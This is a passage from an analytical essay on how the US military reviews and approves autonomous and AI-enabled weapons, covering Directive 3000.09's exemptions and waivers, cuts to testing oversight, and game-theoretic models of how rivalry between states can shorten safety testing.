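The last row of the table shows a large gap in the directive. AI decision-support systems such as Maven are not weapons, so the directive does not require senior review of them, no matter how many targets they propose. It also excludes cyber capabilities and mines.

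The exemption for intended use is harder to defend. Just Security points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy are in service as semi-autonomous systems only because of policy. A programme manager in a hurry has an obvious reason to prefer that label. The directive tries to prevent abuse by forbidding commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without specific approval. If the enemy jams the drones' radio link and operators can no longer choose targets, the commander is supposed to ask Washington before letting the drones select targets autonomously.

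### From design to fielding

Engineers can start work on the valley drone without senior approval. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, explained to Breaking Defense that the two reviews apply only once a programme leaves the science-and-technology stage. The first is due before "formal development", which begins at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review for others.

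At that point the army needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. If the drone can't complete its attack within the area and time the commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for more instructions. The three officials also check that the army has a plan for realistic tests and that lawyers have finished a preliminary review. They have no error rates yet, so they base their approval on the design and the army's plans.

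The army then builds and tests the drone. Before fielding it, the army again needs approval from the policy under secretary and the vice chairman, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. These officials must now look at results. The tests must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could make it fail, and engineers must have shown they can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. The lawyers must have completed their full review.

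The directive sets no deadline for either approval and no maximum failure rate. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence", judged against the harm that attacking the wrong target could do. This flexibility makes sense because an error rate that is tolerable over open sea might be unacceptable in a town. But it also means that three officials in a hurry could accept weak evidence without breaking the rule.

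The army must seek new approvals if it changes the drone or its use beyond what the officials approved. The directive lists changes to algorithms, missions, environments, targets and the enemy's expected countermeasures. Moving the drone from a desert to wooded hills in Europe could qualify, and so could retraining it. But if the officials worded the original approval broadly, for example to cover "armoured vehicles in all terrain", the army might never need a new one.

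Calling a mission an experiment probably would not exempt it from the review. Under the directive, even a prototype counts as fielded once it is available for operational use, and a drone that attacks real enemy vehicles would meet that definition. Hegseth's plan to test autonomous systems in combat when possible therefore seems to need approval first, at least under the 2023 text.

### The waiver

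In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The deputy can waive the approval before development, the one before fielding, or both. The directive does not define urgent military need or require a war, and it sets no expiry date for waivers or deadline for carrying out the missed review. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the revised directive with adding design constraints and review requirements but criticised it for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

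The waiver lifts the requirement for senior approval and the checks that belong to it, which is less than its critics sometimes suggest. The duties to test the weapon and conduct a legal review also appear in other parts of the directive, which the waiver clause does not mention. On a plain reading, the army would still have to test the valley drone and have it legally reviewed.

But under a waiver, no official outside the army would have to confirm that the results were good enough, so the army would be judging its own evidence on a weapon it urgently wants. In the first section's example, a minister let drones attack without human confirmation although testers had already found the fault with ambulances. The American waiver could lead to the same outcome even if every test report were complete and correctly filed.

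### What the public knows about its use

In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon issued the original directive, its officials said that no weapon had needed the senior review. The United States may have built nothing autonomous outside the exemptions, or programme managers may have designed or labelled their weapons to stay semi-autonomous. In the second case, the review might still have worked as a deterrent, but officials would have gained no experience of examining a difficult system and set no example of refusing one.

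The Pentagon has disclosed little since then. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing autonomous weapons or already has them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders can't tell how many reviews have taken place, how long they took or whether anyone has used the waiver.

Congress has required more reporting from the Pentagon in three successive defence acts. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made. The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 requires notice of any waiver. A notice does not give Congress a veto, and the committees may receive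 it in classified form, but a deputy secretary who signs a waiver now has to expect questions from outside the Pentagon.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the update, on 5 June 2026, so its 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. The new version was still not public in late September, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a Korean article based on Washington Post reporting. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, or what, if anything, has changed. The committees may know more than the public because of the 30-day rule.

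The president's instructions could support a stricter directive or a looser one. He asked for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for consistency with the memorandum's general policy of rapid deployment and rigorous testing. The provisions to watch are those that set who signs, which weapons are exempt, and who can grant a waiver on what grounds. Adding an exemption for cheap drones, for example, would affect far more weapons than rewording the sentence about human judgment.

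The rewrite also has to account for the new command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that its planners want "service-like authorities", including over acquisition. The 2023 directive assigns testing and legal review mainly to the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command buys its own drones, someone has to decide whether it also tests them. Its approved mission is to build unmanned capabilities rapidly, which is a good reason for someone outside the command to make the final judgement on test results.

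### Checks shortened before and during the Iran war

The directive's text stayed the same, but Hegseth and the White House changed much of what surrounds it. The dates of these changes matter because any cuts made only after the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 could be wartime measures.

| Date | Measure | Main effect on checks | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cut to the operational test office | About half the staff left to oversee tests | Nine months before the war |
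| 9 January 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy | A board to remove barriers; new AI models within 30 days | Seven weeks before the war |
| April 2026 | Revised targeting doctrine | Envisages AI starting actions while people monitor | During the war, after years of drafting |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | Orders faster adoption, but also new test methods | After the April ceasefire |
| 28 September 2026 | Counter-drone memo | Faster legal, safety and security approvals | Seven months into the war, but mainly for sites in the United States |

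Lawmakers created the test office in 1983 to make oversight of operational tests independent of the people buying the weapons. Its director reports to the secretary and to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He called the lost functions redundant and expected to save about $300 million a year. Federal law still requires major weapons programmes to complete operational tests before full-rate production. But a cheap drone may not count as a major programme, and in that case the office approves the drone's test plan only if officials have put the drone under the office's oversight.

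Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on this office to set the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, decide what data the services collect after fielding, and help identify updates that call for new tests. The office also has a representative in the working group that advises the senior reviewers. Hegseth weakened the directive without changing it when he cut the office's staff by half, because the remaining staff can't give the same attention to a growing number of AI systems. A smaller office could still do the work well if it dropped unimportant programmes, but there is no public evidence that it has kept its AI specialists.

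In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that could waive internal requirements not set by statute. The strategy also called for the newest commercial AI models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. It implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Its demand for "any lawful use" of vendors' models led to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

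The 30-day target mainly concerns general-purpose models, such as those that summarise intelligence or answer staff officers' questions. Fast approval is often harmless for that work, but it becomes a problem when staff start using the same model to help choose targets. Security authorisation alone has often taken more than a year, so meeting the 30-day target requires officials to rely on earlier approvals or check much less. Thirty days might be enough to run a set of tests on the new model if those tests already exist.

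The targeting doctrine guides commanders in choosing what to attack and does not approve any weapon. NDTV reported that the April revision describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems in which AI does so and people monitor. The revision also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, which it does not provide. The Pentagon has not published the text. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revision to several years of work on exercises, wargames and other lessons. It is unclear whether the Iran war influenced the revision, although new material on reducing civilian harm appeared a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab. Another official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, but the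 revision concerns future systems.

NSPM-11 contains more evidence for both sides than news coverage of it suggested. In it, the president told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures to match. He also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject and its guidance, which had required agencies to assess risks and run tests before using AI for high-impact purposes.

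Yet the same memorandum requires testing and asks for standard test methods within 120 days. It also proposes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, where distribution shift causes failures. But the White House set deadlines for adoption without specifying what happens when a test would delay deployment, or what error rate would justify missing a deadline.

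Hegseth halved the test office and issued the AI strategy before the first strikes on Iran, so the dates do not support the idea that the war caused these changes. In July 2025 he had also rescinded policies that limited the military's access to drones, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials gave reasons such as efficiency and competition with other powers. The government could still have been preparing for a war it expected, but the biggest cut came nine months before the strikes. This timing weakens the case for relying on peace to protect safeguards, and also the claim that war itself removes them.

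Some rules became stricter over the same period. In March 2026, during the war, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force adopted standard testing guidelines. Since 8 September, a human has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. No public evidence links a particular combat failure to the smaller test office or the January strategy. Those two changes made weak testing more likely, but they don't show how much testing each weapon has received.

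### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 shows most clearly how officials can shorten an approval without abolishing it. It covers weapons and sensors used against hostile drones, mostly around bases and other sites in the United States. Many of these systems defend staffed installations against objects rather than people, so even the autonomous ones may be exempt from the senior review. For exempt systems, the main remaining checks are legal, safety and security approvals, and the memo speeds up all three.

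Lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials should issue interim or conditional approvals and let operators use the system while the remaining paperwork continues. Officials must use relevant approvals and test data from other parts of the government. A single process should cut the time needed to grant an authority to operate from months to weeks or days for systems that have passed their tests.

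*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials must also treat delay as an operational risk. Every approval must have an owner, a timetable and a way to escalate disputes. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the unit that made it must notify the secretary's office. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, JIATF-401.

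Much of this is sensible. Ten days may be plenty for a lawyer who has good test results, because the period begins only when the lawyer receives the information. There is no benefit in testing the same jammer twice because the Army and the Navy keep separate files. According to the Pentagon's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo also leaves the rules for using counter-drone weapons unchanged and does not authorise breaking the law or compromising public safety.

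The memo's weak points are the judgments it leaves open. It doesn't settle what information is "necessary" for the lawyers, so a vendor's own figures might be accepted as enough. Results from an isolated desert base may also be a poor guide to a base beside a city, where a jammer could affect hospitals and falling debris could hit houses. An official under pressure might misjudge whether the two count as the same use.

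The incentives for individual officials also changed. A refusal now requires a signature and goes to a task force responsible for getting counter-drone systems into use. The published descriptions include no similar requirement for an official who approves a faulty system. A cautious reviewer might reasonably conclude that approving a system is safer for their career.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. In this version, officials record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, instead of the deputy general counsel named in the earlier text. The correction also removed a line saying that the deputy would help coordinate a review before fielding.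 Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the changes. The changes may only reflect an internal reorganisation, but they put the task force's lawyer between the reviewers and the general counsel.

### The case for faster approval

Officials argue that slow approval can also get people killed. Unauthorised drones have recently flown over American bases more often, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. A unit with a working jammer is exposed while it waits for permission to use it. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection, and the task force's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, contrasted a slow bureaucracy with a fast threat.

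The war strengthens their argument. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States had lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, according to a news item alongside Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles*. With fewer interceptors left, cheap alternatives against drones are more valuable, and so is approving them sooner.

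Whether a review is worth the wait depends on how long it takes and how likely it is to catch a serious fault, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new jammer would save one life every two years across a group of bases, and its review takes six months. Waiting then loses a quarter of a life on average. If the review has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise bring down a light aircraft with four people aboard, it saves a fifth of a life on average, slightly less than the loss from waiting. Shortening the review to two months cuts that loss to a twelfth of a life. The review is then clearly worthwhile if it still catches just as much, but it achieves nothing if it misses the fault.

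The officials are right to count the harm caused by delay, but the calculation also has to include the harm a system could do if fielded without enough testing. Their case is strongest for a defensive system that soldiers need today and whose failures would do little harm. It is much weaker for the valley drone, which attacks anything it identifies as a tank, and weaker still if the army doesn't expect to need that drone until 2030.

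Former heads of the operational test office have long disputed that testing is what makes programmes slow. Michael Gilmore, its director from 2009 to 2017, argued in his annual reports that testing itself seldom caused long delays and that most of the lost time went on fixing problems the tests had revealed. The THAAD missile defence system is an example, as its years of failed tests reflected poor manufacturing. If he is right, shrinking the test office saves less time than it appears to, because the faults remain and soldiers find them later. Gilmore had an institutional interest in making this argument, and it applies better to large programmes than to a jammer held up by a radio-frequency permit. It is still persuasive for AI weapons, because their errors may go unnoticed in use.

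Some serving commanders also want more assurance than a quick approval alone can provide before they give AI a larger part in attacks. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining targets in future. But he said people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

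### Britain, China and Russia

The United Kingdom, unlike the United States, has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre carry out its weapon reviews. The ministry's general rulebook for AI, Joint Service Publication 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A related policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and the ministry considers it unacceptable for weapons to attack without such involvement.

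The valley drone might be harder to approve in Britain, at least on paper. American reviewers ask whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, while British officials could accept the drone only if they found enough human involvement. But a commander who limits the drone to one valley for 20 minutes might satisfy both. The words "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" leave the decision to officials in each country. The American directive is unusually explicit about who signs, what is exempt and who can grant a waiver, which makes its weaknesses easier to find. Neither government normally publishes the results of its reviews, so outsiders can't compare how strict the reviews are in practice.

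Much less is known about approval in China and Russia. Both are parties to Additional Protocol I and so have the Article 36 duty that the United States lacks. Neither is known to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 with named approvers, exemptions and a waiver. Their weapons might go through a long and demanding approval that outsiders don't hear about, or through almost none.

In NSPM-11, Trump asserted, without giving evidence, that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". American officials who want faster approvals because China may be moving faster can't show how long Chinese approvals take. Chinese officials can read the American waiver clause but have no public record of how often anyone has used it.

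## How rivalry between states affects testing

A government that can't see how carefully its rival tests has to guess, and cautious planners will often assume the rival is ahead. The government may then shorten its own test programme, even in peacetime. Rivalry therefore affects two of the four conditions, whether there is enough time and whether the people in charge use it for testing.

### How fear uses up calm years

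Davidovic and Regan warned of a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations prompt others to arm. Paul Scharre of CNAS applies the idea to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He takes the definition from the political scientist Robert Jervis and adds a qualification from another, Charles Glaser, that making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake, because it may deter an attack. But the rival's response can leave both sides no safer, or worse off. For example, Germany's interest in chemical weapons during the First World War came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered from the gas, and neither side gained much by it.

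A state can respond to a rival's new AI weapon by fielding its own sooner. The easiest way to do that is to cut trials, since most of them come late in a programme and the army still gets its weapon without them.

Suppose an army plans to spend 14 months building the tank-hunting drone and ten months testing it. In month 10, intelligence analysts report that a rival will field something similar within half a year. Nobody expects a war, but the defence minister moves the fielding date from month 24 to month 16. The drone still takes 14 months to build, so the trials shrink to two months. At 20 a day, that allows about 1,200 trials, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 400 but not the 1 in 1,000 the army wanted. The rival then sees the drone in service and cuts its own trials. All of this could happen even if the analysts were wrong.

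Such mistakes are easy to make with AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise. They are writing about systems far more powerful than drones, but the problem is similar. A satellite photograph can show a hundred drones on an airfield, but not whether they select their own targets or how many trials they have passed.

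Rivalry can also pressure states to reduce human oversight. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma, because each side might automate more just to keep up.

### A two-state illustration

A simple game with invented payoffs shows why two sensible governments might both cut their tests. Each state either tests its system fully or fields it early. If only one state fields early, it gains an advantage *A* and its rival loses the same amount. If both field early, the advantages cancel out. A system fielded early fails with probability *q*, and its owner then loses *L*, so the expected loss is *qL*. For simplicity, a fully tested system never fails.

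With *A* = 10, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 30, the expected loss from failure is 6. One state's expected results are:

| Its own choice | Rival tests fully | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 0 | −10 |
| Field early | 10 − 6 = 4 | −6 |

The state does better by fielding early, whatever the rival does. The rival has the same payoffs, so both field early and each expects −6, although each would have had 0 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently.

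If *q* is 0.4, the expected loss doubles to 12. A state whose rival tests now gets −2 by fielding early and 0 by testing. If the rival fields early, the state gets −12 by doing the same and −10 by testing. Both states therefore test. In this game, they switch to testing when *qL* exceeds *A*, which here means a failure probability above one in three.

But a state learns *q* mainly by testing. If both governments believe *q* is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, they field early, and the expected loss to each is 12. Scharre warns that organisations under pressure may distort their own view of the risks, as sociologists have argued NASA did before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986.

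*L* also covers only the owner's losses, such as its own soldiers, equipment and reputation. It excludes harm to the civilians in the ambulance that the drone mistakes for a truck, and to any third state whose ship or border post the drone attacks by mistake. Suppose each failure also does harm worth 25 to these outsiders. With *q* = 0.2, the total expected loss is 11, more than the advantage of 10. A government would therefore test if it counted everyone's losses, but would still field early if it counted only its own. A state's own interest in testing may thus be too weak to protect outsiders.

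With a small change to the game, fear of the rival can be enough to make a state cut testing. Suppose that fielding early alone gains only 4, because the rival can catch up quickly, but that a state caught without the weapon still loses 10. Suppose also that fielding early brings an expected loss of 6 from failure. A state that is sure its rival will test should test too, since 0 is better than −2. If it is sure the rival will field early, it should do the same, since −6 is better than −10. If it is unsure, it should field early once it puts the chance that the rival will do so above one in three. Both states could prefer that everyone test and still cut their trials because they overestimated that chance. A reliable way to check what the rival is doing would therefore help a great deal in this version. In the original version, it would help only if the states could also punish early fielding,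 because fielding early was the better choice whatever the rival did.

The effect of rivalry on testing therefore depends largely on how much advantage a state gains by fielding AI weapons first. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured attacks in Ukraine. If AI weapons mostly help defenders, a state that fields them a year late is in less danger. But Kempkey and colleagues regard the balance between attack and defence as unsettled, and a nervous government may assume that AI weapons favour attackers.

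### A model of a race to build AI

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which any number of teams compete and each chooses how careful to be. They say the model can also apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

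A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. The parameter *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, the teams have similar capabilities, so cutting safety is the easiest way to get ahead.

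In each of three cases, Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at:

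*s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

More enmity or more teams mean less safety, and a greater role for skill means more.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap *Δ* between the leader and the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes large risks.

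Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes all of these cases more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and with more teams the best one is less likely to be weak. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

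In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Knowing only their own is sometimes more dangerous than knowing everyone's, and sometimes less. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they also know each other's.

### What the model implies for weapons

The finding about enmity probably applies to weapons. A state that regards its rival's success as a catastrophe will accept more risk to prevent it, whether the race is for superhuman AI or a better drone. The effect of extra competitors probably applies too, because a state with several rivals has to worry about the fastest of them.

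Other parts of the model fit weapons badly. A race to field drones has no set end point, and a state that fields its drone a year after its rival still gains the weapon. In the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, but a weapon that fails usually hurts its owner or people nearby, and may even benefit a rival. The main exception is a malfunction that starts a war, which could hurt both sides.

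The model also assumes that safety work only puts a state at a disadvantage. But many of the trials that show whether a drone endangers ambulances also show whether it can find tanks. An army that skips them may field the drone sooner but fight less effectively with it. This weakens the temptation to cut tests, at least those that would find faults that reduce the weapon's military value.

Part of the peacetime claim is that calm years give rivals time to tell each other how they test. The result about information need not count against this, because the teams in the model learn about capability, and a state can explain its test methods without revealing how good its drone is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and joint projects to reduce enmity, and they acknowledge that secrecy about capability can make this harder.

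All of this is mathematical modelling of hypothetical teams, which shows how a race could reduce safety but not whether states are in one.

### Scharre's case against calling it an arms race

Scharre argued in 2021 that states were not in an AI arms race, at least in the usual sense of the term. He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, and that most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. He then applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which competition between two or more states makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. The states must also have roughly comparable strength and closely connected defence policies.

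Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race on strength and policy, but thought they did not meet the one on spending. Wallace put normal growth in defence budgets at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes as high as 20% to 25%. Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its defence budget.

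The 0.7% figure supports Scharre only indirectly, because it measures AI's share of spending in a single year, while Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows. AI spending could be small and still double every year. The figure does show that AI was too small a part of the budget to cause abnormal growth in the total.

He still thought competition could produce a "race to the bottom" on safety, because a state might rush a system into service for fear that a rival would field one first. Armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, but they also tolerate a good deal of risk. Accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020.

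His best-documented example of shortened testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager later said that a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case shows that a deadline can cut testing short in peacetime, but this deadline came from the American budget, so the case isn't evidence about rivalry.

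### Defence spending in 2025 and 2026

Scharre limited his claim about spending to the time of writing. Spending has changed since, though not much at first. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* records that in fiscal 2025 the American military spent a whole year on a temporary extension of its earlier budget for the first time. For fiscal 2026 the president asked for less regular defence spending than was needed to keep up with inflation and put any real growth into one-time funds. Those funds brought the total to roughly $1 trillion, a record, according to Steckler.

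By contrast, the request for fiscal 2027 is $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the year before (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026). That would be far above Wallace's threshold. However, $350 billion of it depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures (DefenseScoop, 2026). Without that money, the remaining $1.15 trillion would be only about 9% more than the previous year's total, before inflation. In mid-October Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

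Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* that spending on drones and defences against them would triple to more than $74 billion. Much of that would pay for things that involve little or no AI, such as airframes and drones with human pilots. The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that took over the Biden administration's drone programme, would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. That rise overstates the growth in spending because, as the Pentagon told Task & Purpose, the request gathers all of its unmanned efforts under one heading, including training and maintenance that other offices used to fund.

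If Congress provides the money, it will be hard to argue that American spending in this area is growing at a normal rate. But Wallace's definition of an arms race requires abnormal growth on both sides, caused by the competition between them, and these figures cover only the United States. Competition is also not the only reason for the increase. The Senate committee cited China among the threats, but it also cited the shallow stocks of munitions that American operations in 2026 had exposed. Scharre's premise about spending is therefore out of date, or soon may be, but his conclusion that this is not an arms race has been neither proved nor refuted.

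More spending doesn't have to mean less testing, since a larger budget could pay for more ranges, trials and people to run them. Jules Hurst, the official acting as the Pentagon's comptroller, told reporters that staff of the autonomous warfare group were already testing systems alongside companies and giving them immediate feedback, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Fixed deadlines are a greater worry. On 1 October the acting Army secretary ordered faster fielding of several kinds of autonomous system, including combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", by fiscal 2028, National Law Review reported. Two years may be enough for some of them, but an engineer whose system falls behind will be under pressure to cut tests, as the managers of the Osprey did.

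### Why the US military adopts AI slowly

Most new systems are not reaching American forces quickly, which suggests that fear of China is not making those forces hurry. The Biden administration launched its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, particularly for use in the Pacific. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades that cost roughly $100,000 each. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall.

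Steckler groups the obstacles to AI in the US military into eight barriers and asks which of them would survive a major war.

| Barrier | Example | Expected effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry all the sensors and processors that reliable autonomy needs | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Weakens once commanders see the consequences |
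| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices divided the Switchblade purchase, one for the aircraft and one for the munition | Much faster decisions |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to disappear |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | More output, but no quick replacement for missing parts |
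| Testing requirements | Tests take about 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft | Shorter tests, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | Operators of the Army's larger drones train for at least a year | Still takes months or years |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan reported waiting up to an hour for permission to fire | Faster, but people still approve the use of force |

This is good evidence against the idea that rivalry pushes AI weapons into service before anyone can test them. Steckler expects the barriers to stay high in peacetime and even in a limited war, conditions that fit the American situation fairly well. The United States probably has more time to test many systems than its officials' statements suggest.

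But, as with security paperwork, a delay doesn't necessarily mean more testing. Only one of the eight barriers consists of testing, and most of the others only delay delivery. Suppose a shortage of American-made batteries holds up the tank-hunting drone for eight months. The army could spend those months flying the software over snow and woods on a borrowed aircraft. Or it could wait for the finished drone, keep the original fielding date and drop eight months of trials.

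Organisations that develop weapons slowly can still rush testing. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years from first conception to first operational deployment. The Pentagon nevertheless put it into production before its first test flight, a decision that the department's own head of acquisition later called "acquisition malpractice".

Rivalry may also weaken the barriers to adopting new technology. Steckler says that competition with China and the war in Ukraine have increased political support for faster adoption, and Congress has already passed parts of two bills to speed up purchasing. The measures to shorten approvals described in the previous section have a similar aim. Steckler would keep the barriers that protect soldiers and civilians and remove many of the rest. That distinction is useful, but politicians who campaign against red tape may not make it.

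### Whether commanders reject unreliable weapons

Another argument against the race account is that soldiers won't use a weapon they don't trust, so a state gains little by fielding one early. One example is the warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis. Steckler's most detailed example is the Shadow, a surveillance drone that the US Army began pairing with Apache attack helicopters in 2014.

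The Shadow drone took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Helicopter crews were already busy and had little attention to spare for its repeated technical problems. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. One company commander explained that they had more reliable aircraft.

The refusals protected those units but didn't stop the programme. It ran until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because officers had few ways to report that it was failing and good career reasons to report success. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after it announced the programme's end.

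Refusal also works only for faults that users notice. A crew will notice that its drone can't take off in the rain, but may never learn that the drone has mistaken an ambulance for an army truck. A commander may also reject a good system for lack of training, as the captain's case suggests, and such distrust can delay a well-tested weapon as easily as an untested one.

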